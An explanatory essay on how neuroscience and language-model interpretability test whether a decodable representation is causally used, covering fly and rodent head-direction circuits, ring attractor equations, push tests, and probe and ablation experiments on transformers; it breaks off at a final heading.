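# What ring attractor research teaches about proving that a representation is causally used

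## Head-direction cells, and what it means for a representation to be used

A head-direction cell is a neuron that fires most when an animal's head points in one direction, wherever the animal is and whatever it is doing. Different cells fire most for different directions, and together they cover the whole circle. Neuroscientists have found these cells in vertebrates and insects. The cells combine past sensory information with information about the animal's movements, so they can keep track of direction even when the animal can't see its surroundings. Singer's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* gives the example of a person who turns slowly with closed eyes and still knows roughly which way they are facing.

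Researchers can work out where an animal is heading by recording enough of its head-direction cells, but this does not show that the animal's brain uses those cells to tell direction. The rest of the brain might get its sense of direction from other cells, or might do without one. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have the same problem. They can extract many variables from the activations inside a language model, but often cannot tell which of them the model uses in its computation. The fruit fly's compass is among the best-tested cases of showing that a representation is used, because researchers have modelled the circuit, recorded it, overwritten its state, silenced it and mapped its wiring.

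### The compass in flies and in rodents

The fly's compass sits in the central complex, a group of structures on the midline of the brain. One of these, the ellipsoid body, is shaped like a doughnut and tiled by cells called EPG neurons. Each EPG neuron has its input branches in one wedge of the doughnut and sends its output to the handlebar-shaped protocerebral bridge. The letters stand for the ellipsoid body, the protocerebral bridge, and the gall, a smaller region that the cells also reach. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* writes the name as E-PG.

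At any moment the active EPG neurons form a single patch on the ring, called the bump. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman watched the bump under a microscope while a fly with its head fixed in place walked on a rotating ball, and saw it move around the ring as the fly turned. The bump's position represents the fly's heading, but not as an absolute bearing. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe how each fly learns its own offset, so with a landmark straight ahead, one fly's bump may sit at the top of the ring and another's at the bottom. Theorists explain the single moving bump with a ring attractor, a recurrent network whose own connections can hold one bump at any position on a ring and restore it after a disturbance.

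Mammals' head-direction cells are scattered over several brain regions rather than arranged in a physical ring. Ranck, and then Taube and colleagues, found them in the postsubiculum, a cortical area. *The anterior thalamus provides a subcortical circuit supporting memory and spatial navigation* recounts that researchers suspected the anterior thalamus had them too, because it has two-way connections with the postsubiculum, and that Taube confirmed this in 1995. The signal travels in the reverse order of discovery, from the lateral mammillary nucleus, deep in the brain, to the anterodorsal thalamus and then to the postsubiculum.

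An observer can decode heading at all three stations, but lesions show that the stations play different roles. According to *How do mammillary body inputs contribute to anterior thalamic function?*, destroying the lateral mammillary nucleus abolishes the signal in the thalamus and the postsubiculum, while damage to the cortical sites leaves the signal lower down intact. The evidence suggests that the signal originates in a loop between the lateral mammillary nucleus and the neighbouring dorsal tegmental nucleus. The higher stations then look like readouts, populations that receive a variable from elsewhere and do not maintain it themselves. That label doesn't fully fit the postsubiculum, which helps correct the heading although it does not generate it. *Integration of vestibular and visual cues for navigation, visual processing and perception* describes lesions there that weaken the control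 visual landmarks have over the cells upstream.

### Three claims about one signal

A variable is decodable if an outside observer can read it from recorded activity. A representation is used by the dynamics if its state determines the system's later internal states. In a compass, for example, the bump's current position and any new turning signal determine its next position. A representation is used by the behaviour if its state determines what the animal does or what a model outputs. A good decoder shows that a variable is decodable, but the other two claims need different evidence. The most direct test is to change the state and observe what the circuit or the animal does next.

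To see the bump, experimenters breed flies whose EPG neurons contain GCaMP, a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises in an active cell. Heading can be decoded accurately from this light. In the recordings of Mussells Pires and colleagues, the position of the bump correlated at 0.88 with that of the landmark. But no neuron in the fly takes the light as input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a human counterpart, the blood-oxygen level that brain scanners measure. Scientists infer neural activity from it without supposing that it has any representational function in the brain. A population of neurons could likewise be full of information that nothing in the brain uses, and a decoder would perform just as well on it.

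PFL3 neurons carry a decodable signal that the fly uses to steer, but they do not sustain the compass's activity. The fly has 24 of them. They receive the heading in the protocerebral bridge, partly from EPG neurons but mostly through local interneurons. In the fan-shaped body, another part of the central complex, they receive a second signal that represents the direction the fly wants to go. Most of their output leaves the central complex for the lateral accessory lobes, where they contact neurons that descend towards the legs. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the cells form a left and a right group, each with its own shifted copy of the heading. Each group is most active when its copy lines up with the goal, and the difference in activity between the groups gives the direction of the turn.

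Heading can be decoded from these cells because individual PFL3 neurons are strongly tuned to particular directions. Activating them also affects steering. When Mussells Pires and colleagues used light to activate PFL3 cells on one side of the brain, the flies turned towards that side. Doing the same to PFL1 neurons, which look similar but connect differently, produced no such turn, so strong lopsided activity in that region is not enough by itself to make a fly turn.

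PFL3 activity affects some later internal states, those of the descending neurons, but it does not seem to hold the heading or set its next value. The evidence for this second claim is anatomical, and it is weaker than the stimulation evidence that PFL3 cells steer the fly. Steering also changes the fly's heading, which moves the bump, but that effect passes through the legs and back through the senses. If such effects counted, every cell that steers would be part of the compass, so "used by the dynamics" has to mean an influence that stays inside the nervous system.

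A circuit can also maintain a heading and supply it to much of the brain even though the animal can perform a given behaviour without it. After Jayaraman's group had shown that the fly's ring keeps a single bump and suppresses rivals, Singer reported that the group's next questions included "Can we link it to an action the animal makes?" For rodents, *Why Isn't the Head Direction System Necessary for Direction?* (Dillingham and Vann, 2019) reviews a recurrent finding that animals without the regions that generate the signal can still perform tasks that depend on telling directions apart.

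### The same question inside a language model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers that the network's units take along the way are its activations. Each layer has two main parts: an attention block, which lets one token position take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, from which later layers read. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in a form that amounts to this:

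stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so that output stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. A transformer's "later internal states" are therefore the activations in later layers and at later positions in the text.

Interpretability researchers observe these states with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a variable from the activations. They commonly intervene in two ways. Ablation removes a component or direction, by setting it to zero or an average, to test whether the model needs it. Activation patching replaces some activations from one run with those from another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with *Paris*, and "The Colosseum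 is in", which it completes with *Rome*. The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers *Paris*, that activation was sufficient to change the answer in that context.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) applied all of these tools to a task simple enough that the right variables are known beforehand. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Two natural variables are depth, the number of brackets open at a given point, and distance, how far apart two brackets lie in the nested structure. Probes recovered depth with a correlation of 0.67 and distance with a correlation of 0.35. The researchers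 then deleted the directions the probes had found, replacing an activation vector *h* with *h* − *Ph*, where *P* projects onto those directions.

Removing eight dimensions picked out by the distance probe lowered accuracy on widely separated bracket pairs by only 1.5 percentage points, whereas removing eight random dimensions lowered it by 48.5. In harder versions of the task, blocking attention from a closing bracket to its true partner lowered accuracy by about 97 points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. So depth and distance appear to be like the glow of GCaMP, which researchers can read but the brain doesn't use.

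That conclusion holds only for one place in the network. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines where attention goes. Attention to the correct bracket then fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from a normal level near 1. A likely reason for the difference is that the probes were fitted to the final layer's output. By then the attention block has already fetched the matching bracket, so deleting the directions there is too late to disturb the search, even though the network may have used the signal earlier.

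Work on language models also gives reason for caution. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model gave the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer still picked out the right one 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones the model uses.

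### How recent work states the question

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the histories of neuroscience and interpretability and find the same inferential mistakes in both. They propose five principles for moving from an observation to a claim about mechanism, and warn more generally that every result depends on how one measures it. Two of the principles bear directly on whether a representation is used.

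Hu and colleagues distinguish represented information, which is everything a decoder could extract, from the information that downstream computations use. They cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, though only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. They advise removing or changing the information and checking whether "downstream states or behavior" change as expected. That phrase combines two outcomes that the fly and rodent research separates. A change in behaviour doesn't show that the circuit maintains its state through the representation in question, and if the circuit changes, the effect on behaviour still has to be tested.

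The other principle separates causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a component matters without settling what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region stops normal singing at once, but the birds recover from the deficit caused by permanently destroying it. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shock that sudden silencing gives to downstream circuits. Self-repair is a similar complication in language models, where later components partly compensate for an ablated one.

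Flies need EPG neurons to keep a straight course at an arbitrary angle to a landmark, and Mussells Pires and colleagues found that flies with some of their PFL3 cells silenced were worse at keeping to remembered directions. Both cell types causally affect steering, but silencing alone would not reveal that EPG neurons hold the heading while PFL3 cells compare it with a goal. To find that out, an experimenter needs to test something that the two roles predict differently, such as whether a heading imposed by stimulating the cells persists after the stimulation ends.

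Baker and colleagues, who are philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort their fields' requirements for a representation into three levels. At the most permissive level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. Heart rate then represents excitement, and any layer of a network represents its input. This usage is common in machine learning. The middle level also requires that the information serve the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. The retina's signals, for instance, contain the identity of a seen object, but in a form too tangled for a simple decoder to extract. Neuroscientists who train linear decoders usually work at this level. At the strictest level, which many philosophers favour, the state must actually have a causal effect on what happens downstream.

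The review also divides actual use into influence on outward behaviour and influence on other parts of the system. Its example of the second is working memory, where neurons may hold an item that the animal never needs to act on, but the memory system has still used their activity. This internal use is broader than use by the dynamics as defined above, since it would include the effect of a PFL3 neuron on a descending neuron. When the group polled visitors to its poster at a 2024 computational neuroscience conference, some rated their published claims as less demanding than their own thinking, and none did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers are thinking about use when they publish evidence of information.

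Researchers disagree about whether a representation has to be used to count as one. Baker and colleagues don't choose a side, because they think each level serves different research. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts activations as representing a property only if they correlate with it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations could also get the property wrong. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues come close to this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) by requiring that a representation have the function of encoding information and so driving appropriate behaviour. They acknowledge that machine learning researchers often apply the word to any intermediate pattern of activity. Hu and colleagues are more permissive, since they call information represented before anyone has asked whether it is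 used.

A narrower dispute, over whether to define representation relative to a task, matters more for experiments. The philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 that a representation must be used by a system to perform a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions closely related to use but objects to including the task in the definition, because every attribution then holds for that task alone and explains less. The rodent evidence favours Harding, at least on how to test for use. If animals can lose the head-direction signal and still pass some tests of direction, the claim that behaviour uses the signal is unclear until someone names the behaviour.

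The rest of the disagreement is largely about the word "represent". Suppose a population of neurons carries information about heading, but nothing downstream responds to it. Hu and colleagues would say the neurons represent heading and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* would not, but the two positions predict the same result from every experiment on those cells. The choice of word matters mostly to readers of a finished paper, because "the network represents heading" could be based on a decoder alone or on an intervention as well.

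## The ring attractor model and what it predicts

How a population of neurons is connected determines whether a heading imposed on it should persist. The ring attractor model predicts this exactly for one simple pattern of connections. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines an attractor as the smallest set of states towards which all nearby states eventually flow. A state is the activity of every neuron at one moment, so the state of a 100-neuron network is a list of 100 numbers. In a ring attractor, the set is a closed loop of states, one for each direction the bump can point.

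Ben-Yishai, Lev Bar-Or and Sompolinsky (1995) introduced the equations in *Theory of orientation tuning in visual cortex* to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. Other theorists soon built similar models of head-direction cells.

### Building the model

The model has N neurons, each with a preferred direction θ_i, spaced evenly around the circle. The ring consists of these preferred directions and the connections that depend on them. Khona and Fiete point out that scrambling the neurons' locations changes nothing as long as the connections stay the same. One model can therefore apply both to the fly's doughnut-shaped circuit and to the scattered cells of mammals.

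Let r_i be the firing rate of neuron i. It changes according to

τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + [ I + (1/N) Σ_j (−J0 + J1 cos(θ_i − θ_j)) r_j ]_+

The term −r_i makes activity die away over a time of about τ unless input sustains it. The bracket holds the neuron's total input, and the small plus sign means a negative total counts as zero, since a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. I is a steady input, the same for every neuron, so it carries no information about heading. The sum is the input from the rest of the ring. J0 sets how strongly every neuron inhibits every other, and J1 sets the strength of the part of their interaction that depends on preferred direction. The cosine is positive for neurons with similar preferred directions and negative for neurons on opposite sides, so neighbours excite each other if J1 is larger than J0. *Response retention and apparent motion effect in visual cortex models*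 uses an equation of the same form, with 300 populations around the ring.

One steady state is dull. If every neuron fires at the same rate r, the cosines cancel around the circle and r = I/(1 + J0). To find out whether this state lasts, add a small ripple, ε cos(θ_i − ψ), which makes neurons near the angle ψ slightly more active and those opposite slightly less. The uniform inhibition doesn't react, because the ripple averages to zero. The cosine connections feed the ripple back to the neurons multiplied by J1/2, the half being the average of a squared cosine around a circle. The ripple's size therefore obeys

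τ dε/dt = (J1/2 − 1) ε

If J1 is above 2, the ripple grows, however small it was; if J1 is below 2, it shrinks and the ring returns to uniform activity. *Modeling Feature Selectivity in Local Cortical Circuits* (Hansel and Sompolinsky, 1998) derives the same threshold. Ben-Yishai and colleagues give the threshold as 2 divided by the gain, which is how steeply a neuron's firing rises with its input. The gain is 1 in the equation above.

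Growth stops once the neurons far from ψ have fallen silent. What remains is a bump:

r_i = A [cos(θ_i − ψ) − cos θ_c]_+

Here A sets the bump's height and θ_c is half its width. In a large ring the width depends only on J1, through the condition J1 (θ_c − ½ sin 2θ_c) = 2π, with angles in radians. The bump covers the whole circle at J1 = 2 and half of it at J1 = 4, and at J1 = 6 it reaches about 75° to either side of its peak. At J1 = 4 the height is πI/J0, so a stronger common drive makes the bump taller without changing its width. The inhibition must also be strong enough to keep the activity of the whole ring from growing without limit.

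These equations don't fix ψ, so the bump can sit at any angle. A small initial unevenness in the activity determines where it forms. The heading is therefore stored in the activity itself, while the connections only guarantee that a single bump exists.

### Turning, noise and drift

To work as a compass, the bump has to move when the animal turns. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, add a second set of connections, v sin(θ_i − θ_j), whose strength v is proportional to turning speed. When the bump is at ψ, these connections increase input to neurons on one side of it and reduce input to those on the other, so activity grows at the leading edge, fades at the trailing edge, and the bump moves. For small v in a large ring, it moves at about v/(J1τ) radians per unit of time, regardless of its position. Its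 position is then its starting position plus the sum of all the turns since, so the model's dynamics use the heading that the bump holds.

Real synapses do not change strength from moment to moment with the animal's speed. Khona and Fiete describe a more plausible arrangement, in which the circuit contains copies of the ring with slightly offset connections. One copy alone would keep pushing the bump clockwise, and another would keep pushing it anticlockwise. While the animal is still, the two pushes cancel. A turning signal excites one copy more than the other, and the bump moves in the direction that copy pushes. The fly has neurons tuned to both heading and turning speed, which suit this role.

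Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, distinguish noise that changes the shape of the bump from noise that moves it along the ring. If a few neurons far from the bump start firing, inhibition from the bump silences them, and the shape recovers within a few multiples of τ. If noise shifts the whole bump by 2°, nothing returns it to its old position, because the new position is also a steady state. Hansel and Sompolinsky calculated that the shape recovers quickly, while the time for the position to recover grows without limit as any directional input to the ring gets weaker.

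Most random noise is harmless, because if each of N neurons fluctuates independently, only about 1/N of the variance lies along the ring and the network removes the rest. The noise along the ring accumulates and makes the heading drift. Khona and Fiete give the variance of this drift as proportional to T/N for a one-dimensional attractor, where T is the time elapsed. The typical error therefore doubles when the animal spends four times as long without a landmark, and halves in a network with four times as many neurons. A population that holds its own heading should drift in this way, but not one that merely relays an accurate signal from elsewhere, so a little drift in darkness is some evidence for an attractor somewhere in the system.

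### Four criteria for an attractor

Khona and Fiete turn the theory into four predictions that experimenters can check in recordings:

1. The population's states lie on or near a low-dimensional set, such as a ring.
2. After a disturbance, the state quickly flows back to that set.
3. The set is invariant. The same states, and the same relationships between cells, persist over time, after directional input has gone, and across environments and behavioural states, even if the match between internal states and the outside world changes.
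4. In a network that integrates, equal changes in the outside variable take up equal lengths of the set. A 10° turn should move the state as far along the ring at north as at east.

A ring in the data is weak evidence of a ring attractor because heading is itself a single circular variable. If J0 and J1 are both zero, the neurons have no connections with each other. But if each neuron receives an input tuned to some direction, the population's state will still trace out a ring as the animal turns, and a decoder will read the heading from it. The ring then comes entirely from the input. Khona and Fiete add that this can happen even when the animal's behaviour and inputs are complicated, if the signals pass through a low-dimensional projection before they reach the neurons.

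Such a network may also pass the second test. If an experimenter disturbs unconnected neurons, the disturbance disappears within a few τ because nothing sustains it. The population returns to the ring, as it would in an attractor network, but only because the input puts it there.

For this reason Khona and Fiete call invariance the "essential, defining prediction". When outside input drives a population, the relationships between cells can change with the input. In an attractor, the recurrent connections create those relationships, so two cells whose preferred directions lie 30° apart in one room should stay 30° apart in another, in darkness, and during sleep, when little information about heading comes in. The preferred directions may rotate relative to the room, but they should all rotate together. The best conditions for testing this are those Khona and Fiete call effectively autonomous,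 where inputs are steady and don't favour any position on the ring.

The circuit that holds the eyes still illustrates this reasoning. A brief command moves the eye, and neurons in the brainstem then fire steadily at a rate that keeps it in its new position, even in the dark. The possible rates form a line instead of a ring. Single neurons in this circuit do not keep firing after a brief pulse of injected current, and drugs that weaken the synapses make the eye drift from its position. The persistent firing therefore comes from the connections between the cells.

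Invariance doesn't show which population generates the attractor, because a population that faithfully copies a ring attractor will also show a ring, return to it after disturbances, keep its cell-to-cell relationships in the dark and space its headings equally. To distinguish a copy from the source, Khona and Fiete propose pushing the population's state along the ring and then stopping. The new state should persist if the population generates the attractor or lies upstream of it, but not if it lies downstream.

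### An attractor and its readout

A minimal readout takes one more line of mathematics. Give each neuron in the ring attractor a partner, with firing rate s_i, that listens to it and to nothing else:

τ ds_i/dt = −s_i + r_i

When the animal faces 90°, both populations settle into the same bump at 90°, so a decoder trained on either will do equally well. The same is true of decoders trained on hours of ordinary behaviour, provided the animal turns slowly compared with τ.

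Now push the ring attractor's bump to 180° with a strong external input and release it. It stays near 180°, apart from slow drift, and the readout joins it there within a few τ. Next, start again at 90° and push only the readout to 180°. On release its activity is a mixture of two bumps:

s_i(t) = e^(−t/τ) × (bump at 180°) + (1 − e^(−t/τ)) × (bump at 90°)

The table gives the heading an observer would decode by treating each neuron's preferred direction as an arrow, weighting it by the neuron's firing, and adding up the arrows.

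| Time since release | Displaced pattern left in the readout | Heading decoded from the pushed readout | Heading decoded from the pushed attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 180° | 180° |
| τ | 37% | 120° | near 180° |
| 2τ | 14% | 99° | near 180° |
| 3τ | 5% | 93° | near 180° |

After 3τ only 5% of the displaced pattern is left, and the decoded heading is 3° from where it began. The ring attractor never moved in this second experiment because no connection runs from the readout back to it.

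How the bump returns is also informative. In the readout, the bump at 180° fades while the one at 90° grows back. Ben-Yishai and colleagues simulated a similar case in their visual model by suddenly changing the angle of an edge from 0° to 60°. Without direction-dependent connections, the old bump faded as the new one grew, and cells tuned to 30° stayed silent throughout. With strong direction-dependent connections and a weakly tuned input, the bump travelled through the cells in between. With a time constant of 5 milliseconds, they predicted it would rotate at 200 to 400° per second.

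The push test can mislead in two ways. If a landmark stays visible at 90°, it can pull a ring attractor's bump back there after the push, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the population is a readout. Measuring too soon can lead to the opposite mistake, because a readout also takes time to return. Noorman and colleagues use a τ of 0.1 seconds, so a readout in their model would need about 0.3 seconds, and the calcium indicators that make the bump visible are also slow. A heading that persists for several seconds in darkness is therefore much better evidence of a ring attractor than one that persists for a fraction of a second. Kim and colleagues imposed headings on the fly's compass in 2017, and their results are best considered alongside other experiments that write a state into a circuit.

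### How few neurons will do

The derivation above assumes the ring has a neuron for every angle, but the fly's ring does not. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) simplified the anatomy of the fly's compass to its effective connections and got a ring with eight repeating units. Theorists had expected so small a ring to hold only a few headings well. In their account, the bump can rest at any angle if the ring has infinitely many neurons, but with few neurons it drifts to the nearest of a few stable angles.

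Noorman and colleagues predicted that dips would make the bump drift to the same few positions whenever the fly stops, stay still during slow turns, and move unevenly during faster ones. They then imaged the compass neurons of ten flies walking on a ball in darkness. When the flies stood still, the change in the bump's position was most often close to zero, and the bump showed no sign of collecting at 8 or 16 favoured positions. In several flies, the bump also followed turns smoothly from every starting position.

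In the model, a ring of N neurons has a completely flat track at N − 3 exact values of J1. For six neurons, these values are 12, 4 and 2.4. The smallest ring that works with these connections has four neurons.

The four-neuron case is simple enough to check by hand. With neurons at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and J1 set to 4, only the first two fire when the heading is between 0° and 90°. Their combined rate always settles at 4I/J0, but any division of that total between them is a steady state. An even split represents 45°, and a split of about 63 to 37 represents 30°. The two neurons can therefore hold any heading in that range, and each neighbouring pair does the same for its own quarter of the circle. As the bump crosses from one quarter to the next, one neuron falls silent just as another begins to fire.

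J1 has to be set precisely. If it is 10% too high and τ is 0.1 seconds, any difference between the two neurons' rates grows 2.7-fold every second until only one neuron is active, and the bump ends up at 0° or 90°. If J1 is slightly too low, the rates even out and the bump drifts to 45°. Noorman and colleagues found that tolerance for such errors and resistance to noise both grow in proportion to the number of neurons. Large rings still need tuning, because irregular connections also make the bump drift toward certain angles.

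Nobody knows whether the fly tunes its synapses this finely. Noorman and colleagues observed less drift than their model predicts, and suggest that properties of individual neurons, which the model leaves out, may help hold the bump steady. Khona and Fiete regard the evidence for a one-dimensional ring as more complete in mammals than in the fly, and note that the insect circuit might carry information about distance travelled as well as heading.

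Push tests also need to be interpreted differently in small rings, because a slightly mistuned ring would hold an imposed heading at some positions and let it drift from others. If a heading written at 180° settled at 165°, that wouldn't show that the population is a readout, because a readout would have returned all the way to 90°. It helps to write headings at many positions and see where each one settles.

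### Ring attractors in trained networks

In all the models so far, a theorist chose the connections. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019), Cueva, Wang and colleagues used training to set them. They started with 100 artificial neurons connected at random and gave the network a starting direction, followed by a signal for turning speed. They adjusted the connections until two output units tracked the sine and cosine of the current heading over runs equivalent to 12.5 seconds. They imposed no structure on the connections inside the network, except that neurons could not connect to themselves.

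Twelve neurons ended up inactive, and the other 88 fell into groups that resemble those in the fly. Compass units responded to heading but barely to turning speed. Shifter units responded to both and formed a clockwise and an anticlockwise group. Compass units with similar preferred directions came to excite each other and those with opposite directions to inhibit each other, a pattern much like the cosine in the equation above. Each shifter group's connections were offset in that group's turning direction.

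Researchers know every connection in such a network and can cut or restore any of them exactly, which is hard to do in an animal. Cueva and colleagues cut connections while the network was holding a fixed heading. When they cut the connections from the compass units, the bump dissolved into diffuse activity and the output became inaccurate. When they restored the connections, a bump formed again without external input, as expected from the instability above J1 = 2. Cutting the connections from the clockwise shifters made the bump rotate anticlockwise, which showed that the two groups of shifters had been pushing the bump in opposite directions. The compass units still held a steady bump when both groups were cut off.

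They also ran the network 180 times with added noise and plotted its states. Two dimensions captured 91% of the variance, and in those dimensions the states formed a ring on which position corresponded to heading. These plots alone would satisfy only the weakest of Khona and Fiete's criteria, but together with the cuts they are strong evidence that both the network's dynamics and its output use the ring.

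The two output units in the same network are a readout. An observer can recover the heading exactly from them, because the network was trained to output it there. But they send nothing back to the other neurons, so deleting them would not change the bump.

Vafidis, Owald and colleagues (2022), in *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models*, asked how an insect could learn such connections without an engineer to compute the errors. Their model has 60 heading cells and 60 cells that respond to turning. While the simulated fly can see, vision puts a bump at the correct place on the ring. Each heading cell compares its actual firing with the firing that its inputs from the rest of the circuit would predict, and adjusts those inputs to shrink the difference:

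change in connection = learning rate × (actual firing − predicted firing) × signal from the sending cell

All three quantities are available at the synapse, so a real neuron could plausibly follow the rule. After learning, Vafidis and colleagues switched off the model's visual input, and the bump kept moving at almost exactly the right speed for turns of up to 500° per second. In 1,000 simulated minutes of darkness, errors diffused at 24.5 square degrees per second, and most were still under 60° at the end. The bump is less accurate in real flies, where its correlation with the true heading in darkness ranged from 0.3 to 0.95 across animals, compared with close to 1 in the model.

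Vafidis and colleagues also ran the push test. They used strong simulated stimulation to move the bump to a series of arbitrary positions. After each move, they left the network in darkness, and the bump stayed at its new position.

The main objection to learning about brains in this way comes from research on grid cells, neurons that each fire at many places in a room, with those places forming a triangular lattice. Several groups had trained networks to keep track of position and reported that grid-like units appeared. To see how general this was, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, trained large numbers of networks with different settings. Two of the three also wrote the four criteria, so they were not hostile to attractors. They report that nearly all their networks learned to track position, but almost none developed grid-like units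 unless the researchers had chosen and tuned the training targets to produce them. Even then, the units lacked key properties of real grid cells. They concluded that the earlier results depended more on "post-hoc implementation choices" than on anything fundamental about brains or the task.

Researchers have since looked for better reasons to expect grids. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) adds a constraint that keeps distances in the neural code proportional to distances in space, which is close to Khona and Fiete's fourth criterion. In the same year, Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others published a self-supervised learning method that produces grid cells. Both methods obtain grids by adding assumptions to the task of tracking position, so neither refutes the objection, although the new assumptions may be easier to defend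 than the earlier ones.

The head-direction networks involved similar choices. Cueva and colleagues used sine and cosine as targets, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Vafidis and colleagues used a visual bump on a ring as the training signal and fixed the wiring from heading cells to turning cells in advance. One could fairly say that both groups built in the ring they later found.

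The objection is weaker for the ring than for grids. A network can keep track of position with many different codes, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that most trained networks do so without a lattice. Heading constrains the code more, because a network that must keep signaling any direction for many seconds after its directional input ends needs a lasting state for each direction. Those states must form a loop, since 360° is the same direction as 0°. Khona and Fiete argue on general grounds that persistent activity and integration over time require recurrent attractor dynamics.

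The division into compass and shifter units is less robust. When Cueva and colleagues trained networks on slower turns, more pure compass units appeared, and when they used faster turns, more units became shifters. They interpreted this as a prediction about species that turn at different speeds. It also means the match with the fly's cell types depends partly on the turning speeds they chose for training.

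## Recording studies: what decoding shows and what it leaves open

Theorists built ring models of the head-direction system to explain existing recordings, which had shown that heading can be decoded from neural activity. Researchers have since measured the gap between decoding and use in artificial networks by comparing what a probe can decode with what changes the output.

### Head-direction cells in the rat

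Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*, gave the first detailed account of head-direction cells. They put each rat in a grey cylinder 76 cm across, surrounded by a curtain, with a white card on the wall as the only deliberate landmark. They threw in food pellets so that the rat would keep moving and visit the whole floor. Ten fine wires in the postsubiculum recorded spikes from single neurons. An overhead camera tracked a red and a green light on the rat's head 60 times a second, and the line between the lights gave the head's direction.

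They recorded 239 cells in 16 rats, classified 61 as head-direction cells, and analysed 24 of these in detail. Each cell fired fastest at one direction, and its rate fell in a roughly straight line on either side. Outside a range of about 90° it fired little or not at all. Peak rates ran from 5 to 115 spikes per second, with a mean of 35, and the preferred directions covered the circle evenly. The tuning was also stable, lasting 23 days in one cell.

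Taube and colleagues found that each cell preferred the same direction everywhere in the cylinder. A cell that merely responded to the sight of the card would have preferred different directions in different places, all pointing toward the card.

A single cell's firing rate leaves the heading ambiguous. If the cell peaks at 40 spikes per second when the rat faces 90°, it fires at about 20 at both 67.5° and 112.5°. A second cell with a different preferred direction can distinguish the two headings, so an observer needs only a modest population to recover the heading. Taube and colleagues concluded that they had found a cell type that "signals the animal's head direction", but they did not test whether anything in the brain receives this information, as the word "signals" would normally imply.

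Neuroscientists later found head-direction cells in much of the brain. Dillingham and Vann list twelve rodent regions, including the dorsal tegmental nucleus in the brainstem, the striatum, and the parietal and entorhinal cortices. According to *Vestibular pathways involved in cognition*, these cells make up 60% of the cells in the anterodorsal thalamus, about 25% in the postsubiculum and the lateral mammillary nucleus, 12% in the dorsal tegmental nucleus and 6% in the striatum.

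Ranking the regions by these shares would misrepresent the circuit. The dorsal tegmental nucleus, half of the loop in which the signal probably originates, would come near the bottom, and the anterodorsal thalamus, which depends on that loop, would come first. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes how researchers arrived at a better order. The cortical areas have two-way connections with the anterior thalamus, which suggested an analogy with vision and hearing, where signals travel from the sense organs through the thalamus to the cortex. Lesions supported the idea, since damage to the anterior thalamus abolished the signal in the cortex.

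### The bump in the fly

In the fly, researchers can watch a whole compass population at once. For *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman had each head-fixed fly walk on a 6 mm foam ball floating on air. When the fly turned the ball, the scene on a curved screen of lights rotated to match. The researchers divided the ellipsoid body into 16 wedges and measured the calcium indicator's glow in each about eight times a second.

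The heading decoder was a population vector average, which adds up arrows as in the readout example, but with one arrow per wedge and brightness in place of firing rate. When the landmark was one bright stripe, all 15 flies showed a single bump, about 82° wide on average, and the decoded angle reliably followed the stripe.

Neurons that detect stripes could have produced that result, so Seelig and Jayaraman changed the scene. If the activity mapped the visual scene, a panorama with many features should have made it wider and more complicated, but they still saw one bump of about the same width. Two identical stripes on opposite sides of the ring also gave one bump, which occasionally switched from one alignment to the other. When they made a single stripe jump by 60° or 120°, the bump usually moved to match. Recordings like these can rule out rival accounts of *which* variable the activity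 follows, which a single decoding score cannot do.

Seelig and Jayaraman also recorded flies in darkness, where the bump followed the fly's turns with growing error. When a fly stood still, the bump's position sometimes persisted for more than 30 seconds, about a hundred times longer than the indicator's slow fading could explain. This result goes beyond decoding, because the circuit had no landmark or movement signals to set the bump's position. They recognised several features of a ring attractor but did not determine the mechanism, because the connections between the neurons were still unknown and processes inside single cells can also prolong activity. The indicator also could not show whether the bump represents the fly's current heading or the one it is about to take.

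### The observer's decoder and the brain's own readout

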